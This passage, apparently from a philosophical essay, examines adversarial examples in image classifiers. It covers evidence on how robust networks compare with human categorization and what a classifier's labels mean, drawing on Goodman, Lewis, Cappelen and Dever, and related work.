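Across 18 CIFAR-10 networks, those with higher robust accuracy accepted sets of lower dimension. Salvatore and colleagues think that high dimension causes adversarial examples, because a set that extends in nearly every direction passes close to every image. They illustrate this with an ellipsoid, a stretched ball, that extends in $d$ of the $D$ available directions. If its centre and the image are both random, the expected squared distance between the image and the ellipsoid is roughly

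$$\frac{D-d}{6}+\max\left\{0,\sqrt{\frac{d}{6}}-R\right\}^2.$$

The squared difference between two random pixel values between 0 and 1 averages $1/6$. The ellipsoid has no extent in $D-d$ directions, so nothing reduces the difference there, which gives the first term. In the other $d$ directions, the image lies about $\sqrt{d/6}$ from the centre, and the ellipsoid's typical radius $R$ covers some or all of that distance.

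With $D=3{,}072$ and $R=19.3$, which matches the range of radii they simulated, the formula gives a squared distance of 510 for 10 dimensions, 470 for 250 and 13 for 3,060. (Their simulation gives about 50 for a full-dimensional ellipsoid, because the formula treats an uneven ellipsoid as a ball.)

The formula explains why high dimension brings a set closer, but not why some attacks still succeed. An attack with a budget of 8/255 can move a CIFAR-10 image by a squared distance of at most 3. By the formula, a network that accepts a set of 250 dimensions should be almost as safe as one that accepts 10, yet attacks still fool the best network on about a quarter of test photographs. Distances measured on real networks show the same problem, since they are close to zero for ordinary networks but about 600 for the sets of lowest dimension, much farther than any attack can move an image.

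Part of the reason is that an attack only has to make a wrong class more probable than the right one, even if the wrong class stays below 0.9. According to Salvatore and colleagues, robust networks typically give a probability of only 60–70% to photographs that they classify correctly, so a threshold of 0.9 excludes many real photographs of the class. Some of the fall in dimension might therefore come from lower confidence rather than better boundaries between classes. For the record network and the class "horse", the search couldn't be completed.

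The comparison with people has another weakness, which is that it is based on natural photographs rather than on all the images people would accept. People also accept a photograph of a dog with faint noise added in any direction. If we simply count directions, the set of images that people accept as dogs also has 3,072 dimensions.

The participation ratio is harder to inflate this way. Suppose the photographs of a class have a total variance of 200, spread equally over ten directions. Random noise of up to 8/255 per pixel value adds about 1 to the total variance, which raises the ratio from 10 to 10.1. Noise with as much variance as the photographs raises it to about 40. So faint noise doesn't close the gap between 10 and 250. But people also recognize drawings, silhouettes and badly damaged pictures, and nobody has measured the dimension of that whole set.

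The two sets were also sampled differently. The photographs came from cameras, while the search for accepted images starts from noise and stops at the first success. If an ordinary network accepts some image very close to any patch of noise, its samples are still mostly noise, so they vary in nearly every direction. One result for CLIP, which matches pictures with captions, supports this. Its accepted set for a meaningless string of letters had about the same dimension as its set for "a photo of a bedroom". The dimension seems to measure how few constraints a network places on an image.

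The samples are better evidence than the dimensions. Images that an ordinary network accepts look like noise, and people can't see the class in them. Salvatore and colleagues also show no recognizable samples for a network with 43% robust accuracy. For one with 71%, they show a recognizable horse, dog and deer, all from classes whose accepted sets had a dimension of 140 or less. So even a network near the top of the leaderboard confidently accepts many images that people can't recognize.

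### Robust ImageNet networks against one another

A network that labels noise "cat" clearly differs from people, but this doesn't show that it draws the line between cats and dogs in a different place. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, therefore looked for controversial images that contain something object-like. They used four robust ImageNet networks, two convolutional and two transformers, with robust accuracies from 42.2% to 62.3% at 4/255. They made the images as follows:

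1. Choose two of the networks and two of eight classes, such as "lion" and "race car", and assign one class to each network.
2. Feed 128 random numbers and a mixture of the two classes to BigGAN, a network that had learned from ImageNet photographs to generate pictures.
3. Score the picture by how probable each network makes its assigned class.
4. Adjust BigGAN's inputs with an evolutionary search, which tries 22 candidates at a time and moves toward the better ones.
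5. Repeat this from at least eight random starts and keep the three most controversial pictures.

The four networks form 6 pairs and the eight classes form 56 ordered pairs, so the procedure gives $6\times56\times3=1{,}008$ images. It doesn't use gradients, so uninformative gradients can't mislead it. Sixty people each classified 168 of the images, with no time limit, by choosing between the two assigned classes and saying whether they were certain, hesitating or guessing. Ten people judged each image:

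| Who or what predicted a participant's choice | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Each of the four networks, on images made to target it | 48.6–51.3% |
| Each of the four networks, on images made with two of the others | 64.6–72.0% |
| 17 other robust networks, on all the images | 67.3% on average (60.7–73.2%) |
| Another participant | 81.3% on average |
| The majority of the other nine participants | 85.9% |

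The targeted networks did no better than guessing, which would give 50%. This was also true for answers that people were certain about and for images that all ten people classified the same way, where agreement ranged from 45.3% to 54.5%. In an analysis that also took confidence into account, only the two convolutional networks showed any correspondence with people, and it was weak.

The result follows partly from the design of the test. For each image, two of the networks give different labels and people must choose one of those labels, so exactly one of the two networks matches each answer. The average agreement with people over the four networks therefore has to be 50%, but individual networks could have been far above or below it.

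Reznik and colleagues checked this with a simulation. For each network, they simulated participants whose answers followed its predictions, with enough random variation added to match the disagreement among the real participants. Each network agreed with its simulated participants 85.5–87.9% of the time on images made to target it. If one of the four networks had sorted these images as people do, the real participants should have agreed with it about that often, but they agreed with each network about half the time.

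The results for the other 17 networks are better evidence of a general gap, since nobody had fitted the images to them. These networks agreed with people 14 percentage points less often than people agreed with one another. The networks agreed with each other only 67.2% of the time, about as often as they agreed with people. Some of the gap may come from the choice of images, which the search had selected to divide networks and not people. Images made to divide two particular people might lower human agreement too.

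Among the 17 networks, agreement with people did not correlate significantly with robust accuracy, accuracy on unaltered photographs or network size (correlations ranged from −0.31 to 0.15). With so few networks, the analysis could have missed a moderate relationship. It also included no ordinary networks, so it doesn't show that adversarial training fails to bring networks closer to human judgments.

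Reznik and colleagues list other limits. All the networks were trained to resist the same type of threat, changes of up to 4/255 per pixel value. The 17 networks differed in training method, data and architecture, so the researchers can't attribute differences in agreement to any one of these. With only one trained copy of each network, they also couldn't separate the effects of a design from random variation between training runs.

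### How training near photographs leaves room for both results

These findings seem to conflict with the experiments in which images from robust networks changed what people reported seeing. Reznik and colleagues explain the difference by pointing out that adversarial training constrains a network's answers only within the perturbation budget around each training photograph. For an ImageNet picture of 224 by 224 pixels, a change of 4/255 to every value has a length of about 6, while two photographs are typically about 130 apart. Training doesn't directly constrain the network's answers in the space between, and the controversial images could come from anywhere in that space.

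This can't be the whole explanation, because Gaziv and colleagues' perturbations were ten times as large as those used to train their network, and people still mostly saw the intended animal. Training on images near photographs evidently also affects a network's answers further away. The searches also select different images. Suppose a network's preference for "lion" over "race car" is the sum of a cue $s$, which all robust networks and people share, and a cue of its own. The preference is $s+a$ for network A, $s+b$ for network B and $s+h$ for people, where $h$ stands for cues that people share with one another but not with the networks.

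A search that uses only network A can raise $s+a$ to 4 by setting both $s$ and $a$ to 2. People then also tend to see a lion, since their sum is $2+h$. A search that uses both networks needs $s+a$ to be high and $s+b$ to be low. Raising $s$ would raise both sums, so the search leaves $s$ near zero and sets $a$ to 4 and $b$ to −4. People's answers then depend entirely on $h$, and each network matches them about half the time.

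In this simplified picture, a network can share a large cue with people and still agree with them only at chance on images that target it. Likewise, success with one network's images doesn't rule out large differences. The 17 other networks fall in between because the search removed the cues they share with both targeted networks but left some they share with people.

Reznik and colleagues suggest that training a network to model what images of each class look like, as well as to tell classes apart, might constrain its outputs for images that fall between photographs. Earlier experiments by Golan and colleagues give this some support, since the generative and hybrid classifiers did best, though the generative one also did not respond to some changes to digits that people could see. Nobody has yet run such a comparison on ImageNet.

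## Consequences for naturalness and for what a network's labels mean

Even if networks and people treat different things as alike, concluding that neither way of sorting is the right one, and that a property is natural only relative to some classifier, assumes that we know what the network is sorting by. For example, a network that outputs "stop sign" for a picture without one has made a mistake only if its output means "stop sign".

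### What a stop-sign detector detects

In *Making AI Intelligible*, the philosophers Cappelen and Dever (2021) imagine a network, StopSignDetector, trained on photographs that people sorted into stop signs and other things. It blinks a light when it gets a picture of a stop sign. They argue that all we can infer from the training is that most of the stop-sign pictures share some structural property, S, that most of the others lack. S is probably a very complicated relation among pixel values that nobody could grasp.

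Adversarial perturbations show that a picture can have S without showing a stop sign, or show a stop sign without having S, because a change that people wouldn't notice can switch the light on or off. Cappelen and Dever point out that calling this "misclassification" assumes that the network was detecting stop signs all along. If it was detecting S, the perturbation removed S and the light correctly went out. They add that two networks trained on the same pictures can sort new ones slightly differently, and infer that the networks detect different properties. These properties could be radically different and still coincide in nearly every case so far, as green and grue do.

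This argument is aimed at someone who wants to stop talking about what the light means and just treat it as reliable evidence of stop signs. Cappelen and Dever reply that the match between S and stop signs might be a coincidence of the training pictures, so we aren't justified in calling the light reliable. This seems too strong. Engineers test classifiers on photographs that weren't in the training set, and a coincidence would be unlikely to hold across thousands of them. The match is well supported for photographs collected in the same way as the training pictures, but it fails when someone alters a picture on purpose.

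The flips alone don't show that a trained network follows a rival property worth naming, because networks with random weights, which have learned nothing, also have adversarial examples. Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri proved this for a wide range of layer sizes. It happens because the functions these networks compute are locally very similar to random linear functions. We could define an S for a random network too, as whatever makes its output high, but it wouldn't track anything in the world. For a trained network, we need evidence that the property predicts something, which the relabelling experiments of Ilyas and colleagues provide.

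### What the training labels contribute

Cappelen and Dever themselves think we can't find out what an output means by looking inside the network. They start from Saul Kripke's account of names. Someone first attaches the name "Napoleon" to a person, and later speakers pick up the name, intending to use it for whomever the earlier speakers meant. A speaker today can therefore refer to Napoleon while being wrong about almost everything he did.

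A network has no such intentions, so Cappelen and Dever look for something in its training that plays the same role as the first naming. Their main example is SmartCredit, an imaginary program that assesses loan applicants. They propose that its output means "high risk" because people labelled the training cases as high or low risk, and training adjusted the program until its outputs matched those labels. By the same reasoning, StopSignDetector's light means "stop sign", so a perturbation that switches it off causes a real mistake.

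Suppose the programmer mislabels three reliable borrowers, A, B and C, as high risk. The output means "high risk or one of A, B and C" if it means whatever property the cases with that label share, but "high risk" if it means what the programmer had in mind.

The relabelling experiment with deterministic labels is a real case of this kind. Every training image labelled "deer" showed a cat, and an attack had given each one a faint pattern typical of deer. The labels fit both properties equally well, just as the emeralds fit both green and grue. A person would have learned to call cats "deer", but the new network relied more on the faint pattern. We can't settle what its "deer" means by asking what the labeller had in mind, because the labels followed a fixed order. Only the way the network generalized favours one reading over the other.

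Cappelen and Dever also consider the idea that an output means the simplest property that fits the training labels well. Which property that is depends on how we score the fit. Suppose an applicant is high risk, but the program gives this a probability of 0.01. The Brier score, which adds up squared errors, gives a penalty of 1.96, and the log-loss score gives a penalty of 2. If the probability is 0.001, the Brier penalty rises only to about 2.0, but the log-loss penalty rises to 3. If the program makes confident mistakes about bitcoin speculators, the simplest property with a good Brier score might be "high risk", while the simplest with a good log-loss score might be "a bitcoin speculator, or a high-risk person who isn't one", which is about as contrived as "grue".

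To choose between such readings, they ask which one would let the program's users learn the most. By this standard "stop sign" presumably beats S, since drivers can use information about stop signs. But that advantage depends on drivers' interests, and somebody with other interests might do better with S.

If what a network's output means depends on its training labels, adversarial training changes that meaning as well as the network's behaviour. The engineer keeps the label "stop sign" on the perturbed pictures, so a pattern that a small perturbation can erase no longer fits the labels. Such a pattern is a candidate for what the "stop sign" output means after ordinary training, but a much worse one after adversarial training.

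### Contents that people have no words for

Cappelen and Dever (2024), in *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics*, take more seriously the possibility that some systems have contents that people lack. Their example is a system that searches medical records, weather data, crime reports and much else to find out why people in some community are dying younger. It identifies a factor present in some hospital patients, a flock of migratory birds and a recent high-pressure system. The factor could be an unnamed disease, or it could cut across our categories so badly that we wouldn't know what sort of thing to look for. They don't have ordinary image classifiers in mind, because people build those to answer questions in human terms, such as whether a bird is a duck or a goose.

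They suggest two ways of coping. In *bridging*, we look for a content of our own that resembles the system's or overlaps with it. In *integration*, we adopt the system's category as our own. We could introduce a word, "gloobish", for whatever makes the system's red light flash. But they say this is too easy, because we could also define a word to mean whatever a line of ancient Greek means, even if we can't read the line. We want "gloobish" to mean the property itself, just as a word we pick up from experts means what they mean by it. They aren't sure that we can defer in this way to a system that may not know anything.

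So far, we can mostly describe non-robust features only by their effect on a network, as in "the pattern that raises this network's deer score". Few people could say more about such a pattern. Robust networks' features are easier to connect to human concepts, because people can often recognize what is shown in images generated from them.

Cappelen and Dever don't think that just anything can have content. They imagine someone who claims that his pet rock is saying that it's snowing, because the position of a rock's quartz crystals determines what it says. He would have to explain how the crystals could function as a meaning, for instance by distinguishing situations in which it is snowing from others. An S defined for a network with random weights has much the same problem. A pattern that predicts the class of new photographs is a far better candidate for a meaning.

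Eklund, in *AI and Alien Languages*, a draft written partly in response, thinks contents of this kind are less alien than they sound. If a network's label stood for a faint pattern, or for the factor behind the early deaths, it would be like "grue". It might seem so contrived that we could never learn to use it, but it would still be a predicate, true of some things and false of others. Eklund thinks it rather obvious that there could be languages with such predicates, and he speculates that some human languages contain words that would strike us this way. He reserves "alien" for languages with a different structure, such as ones without names and predicates, or ones whose sentences aren't true or false.

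This seems right about image classifiers. They sort things into classes, as ordinary nouns do, so non-robust features give us real examples for Goodman's puzzle without requiring a new theory of language. Eklund also mentions but sets aside the possibility that AI systems have no contents and that talking as if they did is merely useful. This possibility is hard to set aside for a classifier, because its label "dog" is a word that an engineer attached to one of its output numbers.

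### Whether the network missed the natural property

A follower of Lewis thinks that some properties are natural regardless of who sorts by them, so a network that sorts by other properties has missed the natural ones. An experiment by Justin Gilmer and colleagues is a clear case of this, and Zack M. Davis's essay on adversarial examples, *Ironing Out the Squiggles* (2024), uses it for a similar purpose. The data were points on two concentric spheres, of radius 1 and 1.3, in a high-dimensional space. A network whose boundary between the classes was an ellipsoid learned from a million points and made no mistakes on ten million others. Yet most of the ellipsoid's axes had the wrong length, so the network would assign some points on each sphere to the other.

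Suppose, for example, that each point has 500 coordinates. A rule multiplies the square of each coordinate by a weight, adds up the results and assigns the point to the outer sphere if the total is above 1. It classifies every point correctly only if every weight lies between $1/1.3^2 \approx 0.59$ and 1. Now let half the weights be 1.4 and the other half 0.2, so that every weight is outside this range. A random point has its length spread fairly evenly over the coordinates, so its total is close to the average weight, 0.8, times the squared radius. That gives about 0.8 for the inner sphere and 1.35 for the outer one, and chance variation puts fewer than one point in ten million on the wrong side of 1. But if the first coordinate has the weight 1.4, the inner point $(1, 0, \dots, 0)$ gets a total of 1.4, and the rule assigns it to the outer sphere.

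The natural property here is distance from the centre. Given the coordinates, the correct rule needs only a single cut-off on that distance, while the ellipsoid needs 500 weights. The network learned a long rule that nearly always agrees with this short one, and nobody would say that the ellipsoid is natural for the network and the sphere is natural for us.

For photographs, a follower of Lewis would have to show that "dog" is the short rule and the network's property is the long one, which isn't obvious. Goodfellow and colleagues traced adversarial examples to the nearly linear behaviour of networks, so near a given image the score is roughly a weighted sum of pixel values. A photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 pixel values. At one byte per weight, we could write down even weights with no pattern in about 150 kilobytes, and a regular pattern such as a checkerboard would take one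 line. We would also have to define a pixel value in terms of light and sensors, but only once.

By comparison, dogs have mainly their ancestry in common, so a definition of "dog" in terms of mass and charge would have to explain what an organism is, what reproduction is and which line of descent we mean. A definition of "photograph of a dog" would also have to explain what it takes for a photograph to show something. A definition of "image that looks like a dog to people" would be longer still, since it would have to include a description of human vision. Nobody has written any of these definitions, but a definition of a weighted sum of pixels could well be shorter than all of them. On Lewis's measure, the network may have learned a more natural property that people miss.

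The comparison depends on which property of the network we choose. The weighted sum describes the network only near one image. A definition of everything that AlexNet classifies as a dog might have to list all of its 60 million weights, which would take 60 megabytes at one byte per weight. We don't know whether a definition of "dog" itself would be longer.

Someone who believes in mind-independent naturalness could also stop measuring it by length of definition. A short definition doesn't guarantee a useful category. "Positively charged and weighing one kilogram" is very short, but knowing that something fits it tells us little else about the thing. Learning that an animal is a dog lets us predict far more, whereas a faint pattern in an image mostly predicts what label people would give it. If we rank properties by how much they let us predict, as Valero does, being a dog ranks far above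 having such a pattern. But Lewis's answer to Goodman was independent of any particular learner because it relied on the vocabulary of physics, and this ranking doesn't.

### Whether naturalness could settle what "dog" means

Lewis also thought that words tend to refer to natural properties. If they did so regardless of what speakers think, and if a sum of pixels were a more natural property than being a photograph of a dog, our phrase "photograph of a dog" might refer to the sum. An altered photograph of a cat would then be a photograph of a dog, and we would be wrong to deny it.

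Chalmers rejects the kind of theory that would allow this. He gives the example of Europe, which has a very convoluted shape. A rectangle would be more natural, so if naturalness influenced reference strongly enough, "Europe" could refer to a rectangular area, and most of our beliefs about its borders would be false. He sees little reason to accept this, because the evidence that naturalness matters for reference comes from speakers' informed judgments, such as that fool's gold isn't gold. A theory that overrules such judgments conflicts with its own evidence. Similarly, no one who knows how an adversarial image of a cat was made would agree that the cat is a dog.

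Schwarz (2006), in *Lewisian Meaning without Naturalness*, makes a similar objection. Suppose I introduce the word "poiu" for anything that is either the number 7 or a member of the Bush administration. If naturalness helped determine what words mean regardless of what anyone thinks, "poiu" might secretly mean only the members of the administration, because they form a more natural class. Schwarz thinks a word can't have a secret meaning like this, since its meaning depends on what people use it to communicate. He also argues that Lewis gave naturalness only a small role, mainly in settling what people believe and want, and that Lewis's theory could do without it.

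So the meaning of our word "dog" seems safe. It is harder to say what a network's label means, because a network has no reflective judgments to compare with its outputs. Chalmers discusses a related puzzle from Kripke. Someone who answers "5" to "65 + 78" may be bad at addition, or may be correctly computing a different function, *quaddition*, that agrees with addition on smaller numbers. Everything the person is disposed to say fits both descriptions. A network that labels an altered cat "deer" could likewise be a bad detector of deer or a good detector of deer patterns. Chalmers suggests that facts about how the person *should* reason might settle which description is right. If not, naturalness might play a limited role in such cases, since addition is more natural than quaddition.

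The people who chose a classifier's labels wanted it to find deer, and they set the standard of correctness. By that standard, its label "deer" means deer, and calling the altered cat a deer is a mistake. But the label then has its human meaning only because people gave it one, which doesn't tell us whether deer are a more natural class than images with the pattern the network responds to.

### Relative to which classifier?

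Someone who takes naturalness to be relative can accept that the network makes mistakes about deer and still hold that the pattern is natural for it. Schwarz thinks Lewis was too quick to dismiss standards of simplicity that depend on a language or a person, such as how simply we can express something in English. We could make the relative view more precise by applying this idea to networks and calling a property natural for a network if the network's internal features express it simply. Goodman's symmetry then applies again, because "green" is simple for us and "grue" would be simple for a learner that had a feature for it.

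A standard of naturalness for networks in general requires that networks share something that people lack. The robust ImageNet networks that Reznik and colleagues tested agreed with one another no more often than with people, while people agreed with one another more often. By this measure people share a way of sorting and networks do not, so we can say at most what is natural for one particular trained network.

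If a network's natural properties are just those it responds to, the claim that it has them is rather empty. A network with random weights also responds to some images and not others, so it would have natural properties too. Quine's spacing of qualities was supposed to explain why our inductions work. Naturalness could keep that role if we counted only the properties that a classifier projects successfully to new cases, which would exclude random networks. But success depends on the world as well as the classifier, so naturalness would no longer be entirely relative to the classifier.

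Adversarial examples transfer between networks, which is evidence that the networks have something in common. Davis thinks this counts against the idea that each network has just overfitted, since separate programs written in a hurry would be unlikely to share a bug. Reznik and colleagues also searched for images on which networks disagree, which must lower the agreement between them. However, Li and colleagues found that adversarial examples transferred poorly between networks with different training objectives, so what the networks share may come from learning the same task from the same photographs.

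In 2024, Huh and colleagues argued that networks are converging on one representation. If they are, there may eventually be a single network standpoint. A relativist would have little reason to welcome this, because if very different learners come to sort things the same way, the most obvious explanation is that the sorting reflects the structure of the world.

Later tests on other questions don't show that converging networks would come to sort things as we do. The adversarially trained networks in the comparison with monkeys agreed closely with one another but did not agree any better with the monkeys. Agreement on ordinary photographs is weak evidence of a shared way of sorting, since "green" and "grue" both apply to every emerald examined before $t$. Networks could also converge because they learn from overlapping collections of pictures that people chose and captions that people wrote.

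Davis, whose interest is in AI safety, considers whether better training could remove the differences. He recalls a 2018 exchange in which Eliezer Yudkowsky expected networks to keep "weird squiggles" in what they learn, which no realistic amount of computing power could remove. Paul Christiano guessed that adversarial training would probably work if the network and its training set were large enough. Davis leaned cautiously toward Christiano in 2024, because the perturbations that Gaziv and colleagues computed from robust networks also changed what people saw. But robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 has hardly improved since then, and projections by Bartoldson and colleagues suggest that computing power alone won't remove the remaining errors.

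Even complete success in eliminating adversarial examples wouldn't settle which properties are natural. Davis points out that a computer can search for inputs that raise a network's loss, but can't check whether they are adversarial examples, because we call them that only when they look normal to us. Engineers who try to eliminate them are therefore trying to make networks match human judgment. Success would show that networks can learn our way of sorting, which a relativist has no reason to deny.

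### Patterns too faint to see

People may also not use non-robust features only because they can't see them. A person with red–green colour blindness may be unable to pick out ripe tomatoes by colour, but this doesn't mean that he disagrees with his neighbour about which tomatoes are alike in colour, or that he thinks redness is an artificial category like grue. He lacks information, and would probably use it if an instrument told him which tomatoes were red.

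Grue is different because we understand exactly which emeralds are grue and still refuse to predict that the next one will be. Someone who can't see a perturbation isn't refusing to generalize from it, so to show that non-robust features are unnatural for people, experimenters would need people who can tell the patterns apart and still decline to generalize from them.

Some of the evidence avoids this objection. People could notice the perturbations that Elsayed and colleagues used, and given enough time they generally still chose the original label. But people can notice that a picture looks grainy without being able to tell one grain from another. Veerabadran and colleagues, however, found that perturbations had a small influence on people's choices even at 2/255, so people's eyes must register something of these patterns.

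A better test would be to make the perturbations strong enough to see clearly, show them to people with the network's labels, and ask them to label new ones. If people learned this quickly, the difference between them and the network would be mostly in what each can detect. If they could tell the patterns apart but never learned the labels, the difference would be in which features each generalizes from easily. If they learned slowly, as a radiologist learns to read scans, the result would be harder to interpret, since Quine expected our sense of similarity to develop with experience.

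For now, the best evidence that networks and people judge similarity differently comes from properties that people can see, such as texture, which ordinary networks weight more heavily than people do. The limits of human eyesight can't explain that difference.

The acuity objection explains why people and networks might use different evidence about the same animals without really disagreeing, as the colour-blind person and his neighbour do. But it doesn't cover adversarial examples, where people and networks give the same picture incompatible labels. If the network's "deer" means deer, they can't both be right.
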